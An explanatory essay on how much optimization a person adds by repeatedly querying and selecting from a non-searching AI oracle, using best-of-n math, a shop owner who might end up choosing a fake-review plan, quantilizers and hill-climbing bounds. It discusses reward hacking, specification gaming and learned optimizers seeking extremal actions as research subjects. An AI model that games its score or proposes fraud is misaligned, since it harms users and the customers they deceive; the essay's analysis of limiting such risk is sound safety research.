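# When people search by hand with an AI that does not search: how much optimization repeated asking and choosing adds

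## What does it mean for a person to search with an AI that does not search?

In AI research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The design is appealing because a very capable system looks easier to control if it cannot send emails, move money or run code. But oracles differ in how they produce answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a potentially dangerous agent whose designers restrict it to answering questions, and they expected most such agents to have reason to manipulate their users through the answers. A non-searching oracle contains no such agent and produces an answer directly, without generating alternatives and ranking them by their expected results.

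A person using a non-searching oracle can still generate and rank answers by hand. They ask repeatedly, compare the answers, keep the best one and ask for something better. This cycle is the human loop. How much of the missing search it restores depends on how one defines and measures search.

### Search at run time

Almost every AI system involves search somewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program fits this definition because it lists moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. It keeps water in the bottle because its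 designer searched through possible tools until one worked.

A neural network can also be produced by search without searching itself. Training is a search in which a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its score on some objective. The finished network may recognize an answer much as an experienced doctor recognizes a rash, or it may have learned to run its own planning algorithm. Only the planning algorithm counts as search over outcomes at run time, because it considers several courses of action while handling a particular question, predicts where each would lead, and chooses based on those predictions.

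Many writers on AI safety hold that this run-time search makes advanced AI dangerous. A search that ranks plans only by whether they reach a goal will reject a harmful plan only if the goal penalizes the harm, and a stronger search can find stranger plans. Hubinger and colleagues worry about "extremal actions" far outside what the designers intended. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI that searches for actions that fulfill its desires about the future will be ruthless by default, while an AI that imitates people will not, because the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless. Rob Bensinger (2023) argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the danger lies in the plans that reach very hard goals, not in any special feature of agents. On that view, it would matter less who did the searching.

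### The map program

The idea of a person searching with a program that does not act goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he assessed a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI and complained that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes that route can change some settings and consider another.

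Karnofsky wrote that a tool AI and an agent AI differ in their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including other high-scoring actions, while the agent carries out the action. He thought a general AI in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

The map program does search, though. Karnofsky's tool compares routes but leaves the user to act on them, and he suspected that considering possible actions and scoring them was part of intelligence. A non-searching oracle neither compares options nor acts on them. It is like a local who names one plausible route when a driver asks the way. A driver who wants a faster route has to ask again and compare the replies without the scores that the map program would have supplied. As in Karnofsky's example,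 the user still chooses a route and acts on it.

### The shop owner's three loops

Suppose a shop owner asks a language model for plans to raise the shop's average review score. The model samples its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different plan each time. Most plans are honest, such as answering complaints within a day, packing fragile goods better, or reminding satisfied customers to leave a review. One plan in 1,000 games the rating system, for instance by buying fake five-star reviews, and it scores very well. Even without any bad intent, a model that learned from people's writing about such schemes will occasionally produce one.

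The base distribution is the set of plans the model might give in response to this request, with their probabilities. The owner cannot see how good a plan is, so they choose by a proxy score, which here is how much the plan seems likely to raise the rating. The true value is how good the plan is by the standard the owner cares about, such as having a shop that customers like and return to. The proxy score roughly matches the true value for honest plans, but overstates it for the gaming plan.

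The owner can run the loop in three ways. The simplest is picking among answers, where the owner sends the same request 20 times, reads the 20 plans and keeps the most promising one. Picking does not change the base distribution, so it cannot produce a plan that the model would never write.

Suppose the owner instead revises the request, reading a plan, finding it tame and writing back that it should bring faster results. The new wording changes the probability of everything the model may answer next, so each round draws from a new distribution. The owner is now directing the model as well as judging its plans, and may not notice where that direction leads. A demand for speed, for example, favors fake reviews over better packaging without mentioning either. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), which combines fiction with an argument, centers on a revision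 of this kind. A user asks a text predictor, which has no goals or plans, for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks "whats a better way?" and gets back a program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

A person can also search by trying answers out and keeping what works. The owner follows a plan for a month, watches the rating and drops the plan if the rating does not move. The score now comes from the observed rating instead of the owner's impression, so plans that merely read well fail. But the owner is still selecting on the rating, and fake reviews raise it too. A trial corrects the owner's guess about the proxy score but does not change the gap between that score and true value.

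In practice people mix all three, often within one conversation.

### Counting the search in bits

Comparing such loops requires a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticized, proposed one in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes by preference, and find the probability p that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would turn up without any optimization. Then

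bits of optimization = log₂(1/p).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates the formula with the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes, the best and the second best, are at least as good as the one achieved. If all eight are equally likely, p is 1/4 and the result counts as 2 bits. Each additional bit halves p, so 10 bits corresponds to one in 1,024 and 20 bits to about one in a million.

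If the shop's gaming plan outscores every honest plan, p is 1/1,000 and the plan counts as 9.97 bits. An honest plan that just makes the top tenth counts as 3.3 bits.

The number of bits depends on how the plans are ranked. The gaming plan counts as 10 bits of optimization when plans are ranked by proxy score, which here is the rating. If the owner, on reflection, would prefer any honest plan to fraud, then every plan in the base distribution is at least as good as the gaming plan when ranked by true value. In that case p is 1, and the gaming plan counts as 0 bits of optimization for the business.

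The measure also does not show how much better the chosen plan is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that bits capture how hard a solution is to find, and a solution that is vastly harder to find may be only slightly better. The gaming plan would be a 10-bit result whether it raised the rating by a hundredth of a star or by two stars.

Luck can also produce a high figure. An owner who asks once and happens to receive the gaming plan has a 10-bit result without having selected anything. Rare results are evidence of selection when they occur reliably. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they describe the behavioral signature of intention as reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would almost never reach.

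### Rare compared with what?

The measure's weak point is that someone has to decide what would have happened "without any optimization", and that choice can change the result enormously. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to set this baseline by their own abilities. A solution that is obvious to a human seems probable and therefore unimpressive, though a chimpanzee might never find it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person who wants and gets the same taco would score differently in each place. The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem.

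Language models illustrate the difficulty. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) guessed the probability that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult mathematical proof, both before training and after each stage of it. He called these guesses somewhat made up. Putting them into the formula gives the following figures for the same correct proof.

| Baseline | Probability of a correct proof | Bits |
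|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 166 |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% | 10 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 6.6 |
| After training on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 1.7 |

When a person searches by hand with a model, the sensible baseline is the model's answers to their first request, because it separates what the user adds from what training already supplied. By Byrnes's guesses, a user who picks the correct proof from a model that has only learned to predict text adds 10 bits to the 156 from training. A small share of the total can still decide the outcome, as with the shop owner, whose 10 bits account for the entire difference between ordinary business advice and fraud.

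The baseline has to stay at the first request even when the wording changes. Suppose the demand for faster results raises the share of gaming plans from one in 1,000 to one in 20. Choosing a gaming plan then counts as 4.3 bits of optimization measured against the new request, but about 10 bits measured against the first. The owner added the other 5.6 bits by rewording the request, and an observer who resets the baseline at each round will miss them.

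### Rarity and effort

How rare a result is doesn't determine how much work it took to find. With the same numbers, an owner who keeps sending the original request will read 1,000 plans on average before the gaming plan appears, while an owner who adds the line about speed will read 20. Their results are equally rare by the original baseline, but the first owner does fifty times as much reading.

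Yudkowsky kept the two quantities apart by proposing to measure intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. A commenter on the same post pointed out that if resources are ignored, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, another reader called the two quantities power and effort. Both matter for the human loop because rarity describes how unusual the owner's final plan is, while effort affects how many owners will get that far. On a weekday afternoon, most people could reach a plan that takes one changed sentence, but not one that takes 1,000 readings.

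### How well real systems fit

The non-searching oracle is an idealization, and the leading models of 2026 fit it poorly. They reason at length before answering and often work as agents. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes oracles that break a goal into parts, generate their own intermediate queries, evaluate partial results, revise their plans and decide when to stop. An oracle can do all this without interacting with the outside world, but many deployed systems also inspect and change files, databases and code. When the shop owner asks such a system a question, it may already have chosen its reply from several candidates the owner never saw. If so, the base distribution reflects the system's choices before the owner makes any.

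A plain language model that writes its answer in one pass comes closer to the ideal, as does the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. Its core is a Predictor trained to estimate how probable a statement is given the evidence, and the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The Predictor can return its estimate directly, or sample several explanatory statements and average over them. Averaging involves generating alternatives, but the Predictor does not choose among them based on the effects its answer would have.

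Doubts remain about whether anyone could build such an AI. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) asks why a highly capable AI, if it existed, would not act directly in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, concedes that even an honest oracle influences the world through its answers, since a prediction can change how likely the predicted event is.

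Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs in separate, inspectable code around the Predictor. That code also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted harm is too high. Their safety argument covers goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse by people or the safety of agents built on top of it.

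## How much does picking the best of n answers add?

When the shop owner sends the same request 20 times and keeps the most promising plan, they are using what machine-learning researchers call best-of-n, with n = 20. This is the easiest of the owner's loops to analyze because each answer is drawn independently and from the same base distribution. Neither is true when rounds build on each other, so the results below cover only picking the best of n separate answers.

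### Where the winner ranks

Give every plan the model might write a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. A plan with rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use these ranks to reduce the whole procedure to drawing numbers. Asking the model once amounts to drawing a rank at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and keeps the largest. The largest falls below some value u only if all n of them do, so

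P(winner's rank ≤ u) = uⁿ.

The winner's average rank equals its chance of beating a fresh plan, which is n/(n+1). If we draw n+1 plans and set one aside at random, that plan has a 1 in n+1 chance of being the best, so the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n+1). When plans can tie, Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that the chance of winning is at most n/(n+1).

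The owner's best of 20 therefore sits, on average, at about the 95th percentile of what the model would write. Measured by percentile, most of the gain comes early. The best answer averages the 50th percentile with one draw, the 80th with four, and the 99th with 100.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Best-of-n makes high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely. The formula above implies that it multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With ten draws, the best answer becomes ten times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about a fiftieth as likely.

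KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers that best-of-n returns. The logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The formula is exact when scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie. Several papers had also treated it as exact for language models before Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound for them. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a chooser who prefers 1. However often the chooser asks, selection can at most make the answer always 1, which is 1 bit away from a fair coin, while the formula grows without limit.

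The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely produce the same one twice. It overstates the change for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same reply. Similarly, the shop owner gains less from choosing among plans that are nearly the same.

| Draws (n) | log₂ n | KL divergence, in bits | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
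|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 18.49 | 4.86 |

The second column shows how many times selection can double the probability of the very best answers. It is also a fair estimate of the bits of optimization in a typical winner. For example, half the time, the best of 1,000 plans is rarer than about one in 1,440. The third column is smaller because it averages over all winners.

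### What the owner gains

The last column of the table assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the owner judges it without error. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for the expected value of the best draw:

E = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for samples of up to 100 million. It agrees with the integral to about a hundredth of a standard deviation at a thousand draws and at a million.

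These gains grow very slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the expected best of n normal draws is never more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The expected best of a thousand draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and increasing the number of draws to a million raises that by only half.

Suppose the shop's honest plans would raise its rating by 0.2 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then the best of 10 honest plans raises it by about 0.35 stars, the best of 100 by 0.45 and the best of 1,000 by 0.52. An owner who reads 1,000 plans instead of 10 reads a hundred times as many and gains about a sixth of a star more. These figures assume that the owner judges the plans accurately. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the chooser relies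 on a flawed score, the true value of the winner can peak and then fall as n grows.

This bell curve does not describe the gaming plan. If fake reviews would raise the rating by a full star, the gaming plan is eight standard deviations above the average honest plan, and a normal distribution puts almost no probability that far out. To find out how often such an outlier wins, the owner needs a result that does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

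### The n-times-p bound

Let p be the probability that a single answer from the base distribution has some property, such as being a gaming plan. Then the probability that best-of-n selects an answer with that property is at most n times p.

The chosen answer is always one of the n drawn, so it can be a gaming plan only if at least one draw produced one. Each draw produces one with probability p. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of choosing a gaming plan is at most n times p.

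The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds whether the owner chooses by careful analysis, on a whim or with intent to defraud. It also covers whole categories of plans, because p can be the combined probability of every gaming plan the model might write, including kinds nobody has thought of.

*BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate the results of best-of-n, derives the same limit for single answers by an exact calculation. For example, a given answer wins as the third draw if it is drawn third, the first two draws score lower, and no later draw scores higher. The probability of this is p, the chance of getting that answer in one draw, multiplied by numbers no larger than 1. The same is true for each of the n positions, so the answer's total probability of winning is at most np.

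In the shop example p is one in 1,000. If the gaming plan beats every honest plan, it wins whenever it appears at all, and the probability of that is exactly

1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

This comes to 1% for 10 draws, 2% for the owner's 20, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The bound gives 1%, 2%, 10% and 100%, so it is nearly exact when n times p is small, but it is uninformative once that product reaches 1.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) uses the same expression for the chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer when the chooser can always recognize one. If the model writes a brilliant honest plan once in 1,000 tries, an owner needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. Those 3,000 tries also give the owner a 95% chance of seeing a gaming plan.

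Going from 10 to 1,000 answers therefore raises the expected rating gain from the best honest plan by half, but it raises the chance of selecting fraud about sixtyfold. An owner who wants better honest advice has little reason to ask for many more than a few dozen answers.

However, long searches favor bad answers only if those answers score at the very top. Suppose 1% of everything the model writes is an honest plan that outscores the gaming plan. The exact formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for best-of-n then gives the probability of choosing the gaming plan as 0.99ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ. That is 0.9% for 10 draws and 3.5% for 100, but only about 0.003% for 1,000, because that many draws almost certainly include an honest plan with a higher score.

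The bound also catches large increases in the chance of a rare answer, which KL divergence can miss. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a company's risk managers could use their limit on KL to guarantee that selection has not taken a model too far from a safe starting point. But KL is an average over answers, so it can stay small when a rare answer becomes much more likely. For example, an owner might read ten plans, take a gaming plan if there is one and otherwise take the first. This moves the distribution by only 0.02 bits but makes fraud ten times as likely.

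### The quality ceiling

John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* uses hiring to show how much testing selection requires. If half of all applicants meet one requirement and half meet another, unrelated one, only a quarter meet both, so requiring both takes two bits of selection. An employer who selects for k bits has to test about 2ᵏ people to find one who qualifies.

Each additional bit requires twice as many candidates, so the candidates eventually run out. Wentworth estimates that an employer who tested all of the roughly ten billion people on Earth would get about 34 bits (the base-two logarithm of ten billion is closer to 33). Real skills tend to go together, which makes the ideal candidate less rare than this arithmetic implies, but Wentworth still expects the exponential growth to outweigh this effect.

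Teaching someone two unrelated skills takes the sum of the two training times, whereas looking for someone who already has both multiplies the number of people to test. Wentworth's theory is that employers still mostly select because training requires a test of whether it is working, and anyone who has such a test can use it to select instead, which takes less effort as long as a few bits of selection are enough.

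Reading time limits how much a user can gain by picking, because the model can always supply another answer. If the shop owner reads one plan a minute, 10 bits (about 1,000 plans) take 17 hours and 20 bits (about a million) take two years of reading day and night. Someone working alone will seldom get much past 10 bits this way. A programmer whose tests check each answer automatically can get further, because a million answers then take computing time instead of reading time.

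Even 20 bits is much less than training contributes. Byrnes guesses that learning to predict text adds 156 bits toward a correct mathematical proof. Someone picking among the outputs of an untrained network would need about 10⁴⁷ draws to match that. This suggests that selection by hand can add only a little to a model's abilities, but it is less reassuring about harmful answers that the trained model already gives once in 1,000 tries.

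### Choosing at random from the top

If the danger is at the very top of the ranking, a chooser can decline the top answer. Jessica Taylor developed this idea in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky had criticized under its earlier name. Her proposal was for AI systems that choose actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system told to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take.

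The guarantee follows from the definition. A quantilizer never chooses actions outside the top fraction q, and it makes each action inside that fraction 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). The same limit applies to expected harm, even harm that the designers never thought to measure. Picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

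The same guarantee holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. The comparison below uses the shop's numbers and assumes the gaming plan scores higher than every honest plan. The gains are calculated for normally distributed quality and exclude the gaming plan.

| Rule | Most that any answer's probability can grow | Average percentile | Average gain, in standard deviations | Chance of selecting the gaming plan |
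|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 1 times | 50 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 91 | 1.54 | 1% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 10 times | 95 | 1.75 | 1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 99.9 | 3.24 | 63% |

For the same tenfold limit, the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-10, and Taylor proved that no other rule can beat its expected score under such a limit. The more useful difference for a person choosing by hand is that every further answer they read raises the limit under best-of-n, while picking at random from the best tenth keeps it at tenfold. An owner who reads 1,000 plans and picks at random from the best 100 still has only a 1% chance of ending up with the gaming plan, but gives up nearly half the gain they could have had from the best honest plan.

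Few shop owners will pick at random from a shortlist, but many do something equivalent when they decide what would be good enough and accept the first plan that meets that standard. If one plan in ten meets it, the accepted plan is a random member of the top tenth, and the owner reads ten plans on average. Beirami and colleagues analyze this method under the name rewind-and-repeat. They find that it raises the score more than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, but less for the same KL divergence. The protection depends on the owner keeping the standard fixed. If they raise it whenever a plan meets it easily, the fraction q of plans that meet it shrinks and the limit grows.

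*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. One setting controls how much the scores affect the choice, from not at all to ordinary best-of-n. The n-times-p bound still applies, because the chosen answer is one of the n draws.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a score that a player could exploit. In one, a jointed figure was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so a system trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games. They outperformed the score-maximizing systems on the real objective in all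 three games.

Imitating all the human games was harder to beat. Only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game, which copied the top 1%, clearly did better, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory had suggested that quantilizers would do best in pinball, the only game where its guarantee strictly applied. The experiments therefore support limiting selection more than they support any particular fraction, but with only three small games, the evidence for either is not very strong.

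### When a small multiple is too much

Both guarantees multiply the base distribution's risk, so they limit the final risk very little when the base risk is high. If the model suggests gaming the rating in one plan out of 20 and such plans always score best, an owner who picks the best of 20 draws will choose one 64% of the time. The n-times-p bound for 20 draws is 100%.

Hard requests cause a related problem because acceptable answers are rare. If one answer in 100 is acceptable, 20 draws contain no acceptable answer 82% of the time, and the owner then has only bad answers to choose from. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that more draws can make the result worse until n is large enough to include good answers, because each additional bad answer is another that the chooser might mistake for a good one.

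A low probability isn't reassuring either if a single bad answer is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose someone asks for a stain remover, and one recipe in a million gives off a lethal gas but looks like the most effective. Picking the best of 100 recipes raises the chance of choosing it to about one in 10,000. People may reasonably accept a tenfold or hundredfold increase in the risk of a bad business plan in exchange for better plans, but hardly anyone would accept the same increase in a risk of death.

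The guarantee for quantilizers has a further condition, which Carey explains in *when to use quantilization*: actions can turn out much worse than their score implies, but not much better. If ordinary actions sometimes do enormous good and sometimes enormous harm, the base distribution may look acceptable only because the two cancel out. A quantilizer can then multiply the harm while losing the good that balanced it. MIRI lists this among the proposal's limits, along with repeated use, where two tenfold increases in harm can combine into a hundredfold one.

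Finally, someone has to know p, the share of answers that are gaming plans. A company that checks 1,000 answers and finds no gaming plan can be 95% confident only that p is less than about 0.3%. For a customer who picks the best of 100 answers, the upper bound on the chance of picking a gaming plan is then about 30%. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, the company would have to check about three million answers and find no gaming plans, using a reviewer who would recognize one on sight.

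## What changes when each round builds on the last?

Few people would read 1,000 separate plans to find a good one. People usually send back the best plan so far and ask for better versions, which is hill-climbing. Each round starts from an answer that is already unusual, so an afternoon of this can produce results that no one could find by picking among separate answers.

### The weasel program

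Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which can be one of 26 letters or a space. Typing 28 characters at random produces it with probability 1/27²⁸, or about one in 10⁴⁰, which makes it a 133-bit result. A computer making ten million tries per second since the beginning of the universe would have made fewer than 10²⁵ attempts by now.

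Dawkins then wrote a program that starts with a random phrase and copies it many times with occasional errors. The program keeps the copy that most resembles the target and copies that one. In the run he printed, it reached the target in generation 43. Even with 1,000 copies per generation, the run would have produced only 43,000 phrases.

The program succeeds because a phrase with one more correct letter scores slightly higher, and its copies mostly keep that letter. If only the complete line earned a score, the early copies would tie at zero and the program would do no better than random typing. Dawkins pointed out that the program measures resemblance to a distant target, while evolution has no target. The shop owner is in between. They have no ideal plan to compare with, but can often tell which of two plans is better.

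### How the bits add up

Suppose the owner's plan has 20 details, each with four equally likely options, one of which is best. A random plan gets all 20 right about once in a trillion tries, so the ideal plan represents 40 bits of optimization. An owner who checked one complete random plan a minute would need about two million years to find it.

Now suppose the owner settles one detail per round. The model offers the four options, the owner keeps the best, and the next round starts from the improved plan. After 20 rounds the owner has read 80 answers and has the 40-bit plan. In general, T rounds of best-of-k can add up to

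T × log₂ k bits.

This is an upper limit, and the example reaches it only because the model shows all four options every time. If the model instead draws four answers at random, the best option is missing from 32% of rounds, and the owner typically gets about 14 of the 20 details right. One random plan in 34,000 gets at least that many right, so the result counts as 15 bits, compared with about 6 bits for picking the best of 80 complete plans. An owner who keeps asking about each detail until the best option appears gets all 40 bits, again from 80 answers on average.

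*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a similar case, a text made of independent parts whose scores average into the score of the whole. Longer texts vary less in average score, so choosing among whole texts takes exponentially more samples as the number of parts grows. Choosing each part separately takes the same number of samples per part however long the text is, but every part has to be scored. According to the paper, though, the parts of real text are not independent, and their scores almost certainly don't combine this simply.

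The advantage also appears with real language models. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), a model writes several versions of the next block of text, a scoring program keeps the best one, and the model continues from there. This method gets scores similar to those from choosing among whole answers, but needs far fewer versions.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of such a procedure is at most the KL divergence of one round times the average number of rounds. The table applies this bound to the shop owner's loops.

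| Procedure | Answers read | Most that any result's probability can grow | Ceiling, in bits | KL divergence in bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 20 | 20 times | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 rounds of best-of-4 | 20 | 1,024 times | 10 | 4.6 |
| Best of 80 | 80 | 80 times | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 rounds of best-of-4 | 80 | 1.1 trillion times | 40 | 18.4 |

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula for a program that chooses again at every block of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit on KL divergence is about 4 bits with two candidates per block and 40 bits with 16 candidates. Both figures imply about 15 rounds of selection within a single reply. Quality increased much less than the roughly tenfold rise in the limit, with the score on the worst-served objective going from 0.68 to 1.27.

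### A much weaker safety bound

The n-times-p bound covers only separate answers. Over T rounds of best-of-k, the limit on the chance of choosing a gaming plan becomes

kᵀ × p,

where p is now the probability that the same conversation would end in a gaming plan if the owner accepted a random answer each round.

This follows from counting every conversation the owner could have had. The model gives k answers in the first round, k revisions of each of those in the second, and so on for T rounds, which makes kᵀ possible final plans. Each plan, taken alone, comes from a conversation without any choosing, so it is a gaming plan with probability p. The owner ends up with one of these plans, so the chance that it is a gaming plan is no more than the chance that any of them is, which is at most kᵀ times p. The owner reads only k × T answers, but the bound has to cover all kᵀ plans because earlier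 choices determine which later answers appear.

If p is one in 1,000, the bound is 2% for 20 separate answers. When the owner spreads those answers over five rounds of four, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. If a lethal recipe has a one-in-a-million chance, the bound exceeds 100% after ten rounds. Guaranteeing a risk below one in 1,000 after 20 rounds would require showing that p is below about one in 10¹⁵, which no amount of testing could do.

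The real risk is often far below the bound. If each answer has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of proposing fake reviews, and the owner always keeps such a plan once it appears, the risk over 80 answers is about 8% however the owner arranges them. The risk is closer to the bound when a bad plan develops through small steps that each look like an improvement. For instance, the owner might first remind customers to leave reviews, then remind only the happy ones, then offer a discount for reviews, and finally offer it only for five-star reviews. If each step is one of four equally likely revisions, random choices lead to the last plan in one of every 256 conversations on average. An owner who sees all four revisions each time and always picks the one that seems likely to bring the highest rating reaches that plan every time.

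### Why a rewritten request escapes the bound

The kᵀ bound compares two conversations with the same requests, one with choosing and one without. It fails when the owner types new instructions in response to what they have read, because those instructions are not one of k answers drawn from the model. One round of best-of-4 can at most quadruple the probability of a gaming plan, but in the earlier example, adding one sentence about faster results made such a plan fifty times as likely before the owner had chosen anything. The owner could also ask for fake reviews outright, and the bound does not limit the effect of that request for any k or T.

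Free typing puts no limit on how much each round can raise the chance of a gaming plan, but a company could restore a limit by replacing free typing with a menu. Suppose the owner chooses one of eight standard follow-ups, such as "make it cheaper", and then reads four answers to it. Each round can then make a gaming plan at most 32 times as likely as if the owner picked both the follow-up and the answer at random. This is looser than the fourfold limit that applies when the owner chooses only among four answers.

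### What compounding requires

Gains add up over many rounds only if good features carry over, new variation keeps appearing, and the chooser can tell better from worse.

The weasel program shows how much it matters to keep earlier improvements. If a phrase has 27 correct letters and one wrong one, and copying changes each letter with a probability of 5%, a quarter of the copies keep all 27 correct letters. At 50%, only one in 134 million does. A model loses earlier improvements in the same way if it rewrites the whole plan whenever the owner asks for a cheaper box.

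Language models continue from the earlier text, so mistakes carry forward as well as improvements. *the compleat cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to exploratory work with language models, reports that generated text drifts further from the original prompt as a session continues. Much of this drift is acceptable in fiction but not in a scientific paper, where a single false claim may lead the model to produce more bad text.

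Variation also runs out if the model keeps returning nearly the same answer. According to *the compleat cybornaut*, training on human feedback makes a model's answers more alike, so some users explore with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then develop the promising ideas with an assistant trained on that feedback. The guide's examples are GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about how much answers from 2026 models vary.

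The cost of poor judgment is easiest to calculate with two options per round. A chooser who picks the better one with probability a contributes

1 + a log₂ a + (1−a) log₂(1−a) bits

per round. A perfect chooser contributes 1 bit. One who is right 75% of the time contributes only 0.19 bits, so a 40-bit result takes them at least 212 rounds instead of 40. At 60% accuracy it takes nearly 1,400.

### Selection as a noisy channel

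This calculation treats the chooser as an unreliable communication line, and biologists can treat natural selection the same way. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a 2026 essay that brings together older results, begins with what selection does to a population. It multiplies the share of each type by that type's fitness and rescales the shares so that they add up to one:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

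In a finite population, the next generation is a random sample from these new shares, so luck shifts the actual numbers. This random shift, called genetic drift, acts like static on the line. Under some simplifying assumptions, the information that selection can pass on per generation is at most

½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) nats,

where the signal-to-noise ratio is the effective population size multiplied by the variance of log fitness. A ratio of 1 allows half a bit per generation, and it takes a ratio of 15 to allow two bits.

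The essay combines this limit with a 1957 result of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In the simplest models, the total "cost of selection" for spreading a gene variant from a share p of the population to everyone is −ln p nats, however strong the selection is. Stronger selection raises the cost per generation but takes fewer generations. For a variant carried by one individual in 1,000, the total is about 10 bits, so at half a bit per generation it needs at least 20 generations.

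Some of this applies directly to a person choosing among plans. Best-of-n also multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on how well it ranks. Getting a rare feature likewise takes the same amount of optimization whether the owner selects for it in one large round or several small ones. Fruit of Preterition also distinguishes drift from readout noise, which arises because selection acts on an animal's body and can only indirectly favor its genes. The owner has the same problem because they judge how a plan reads, not how it will work.

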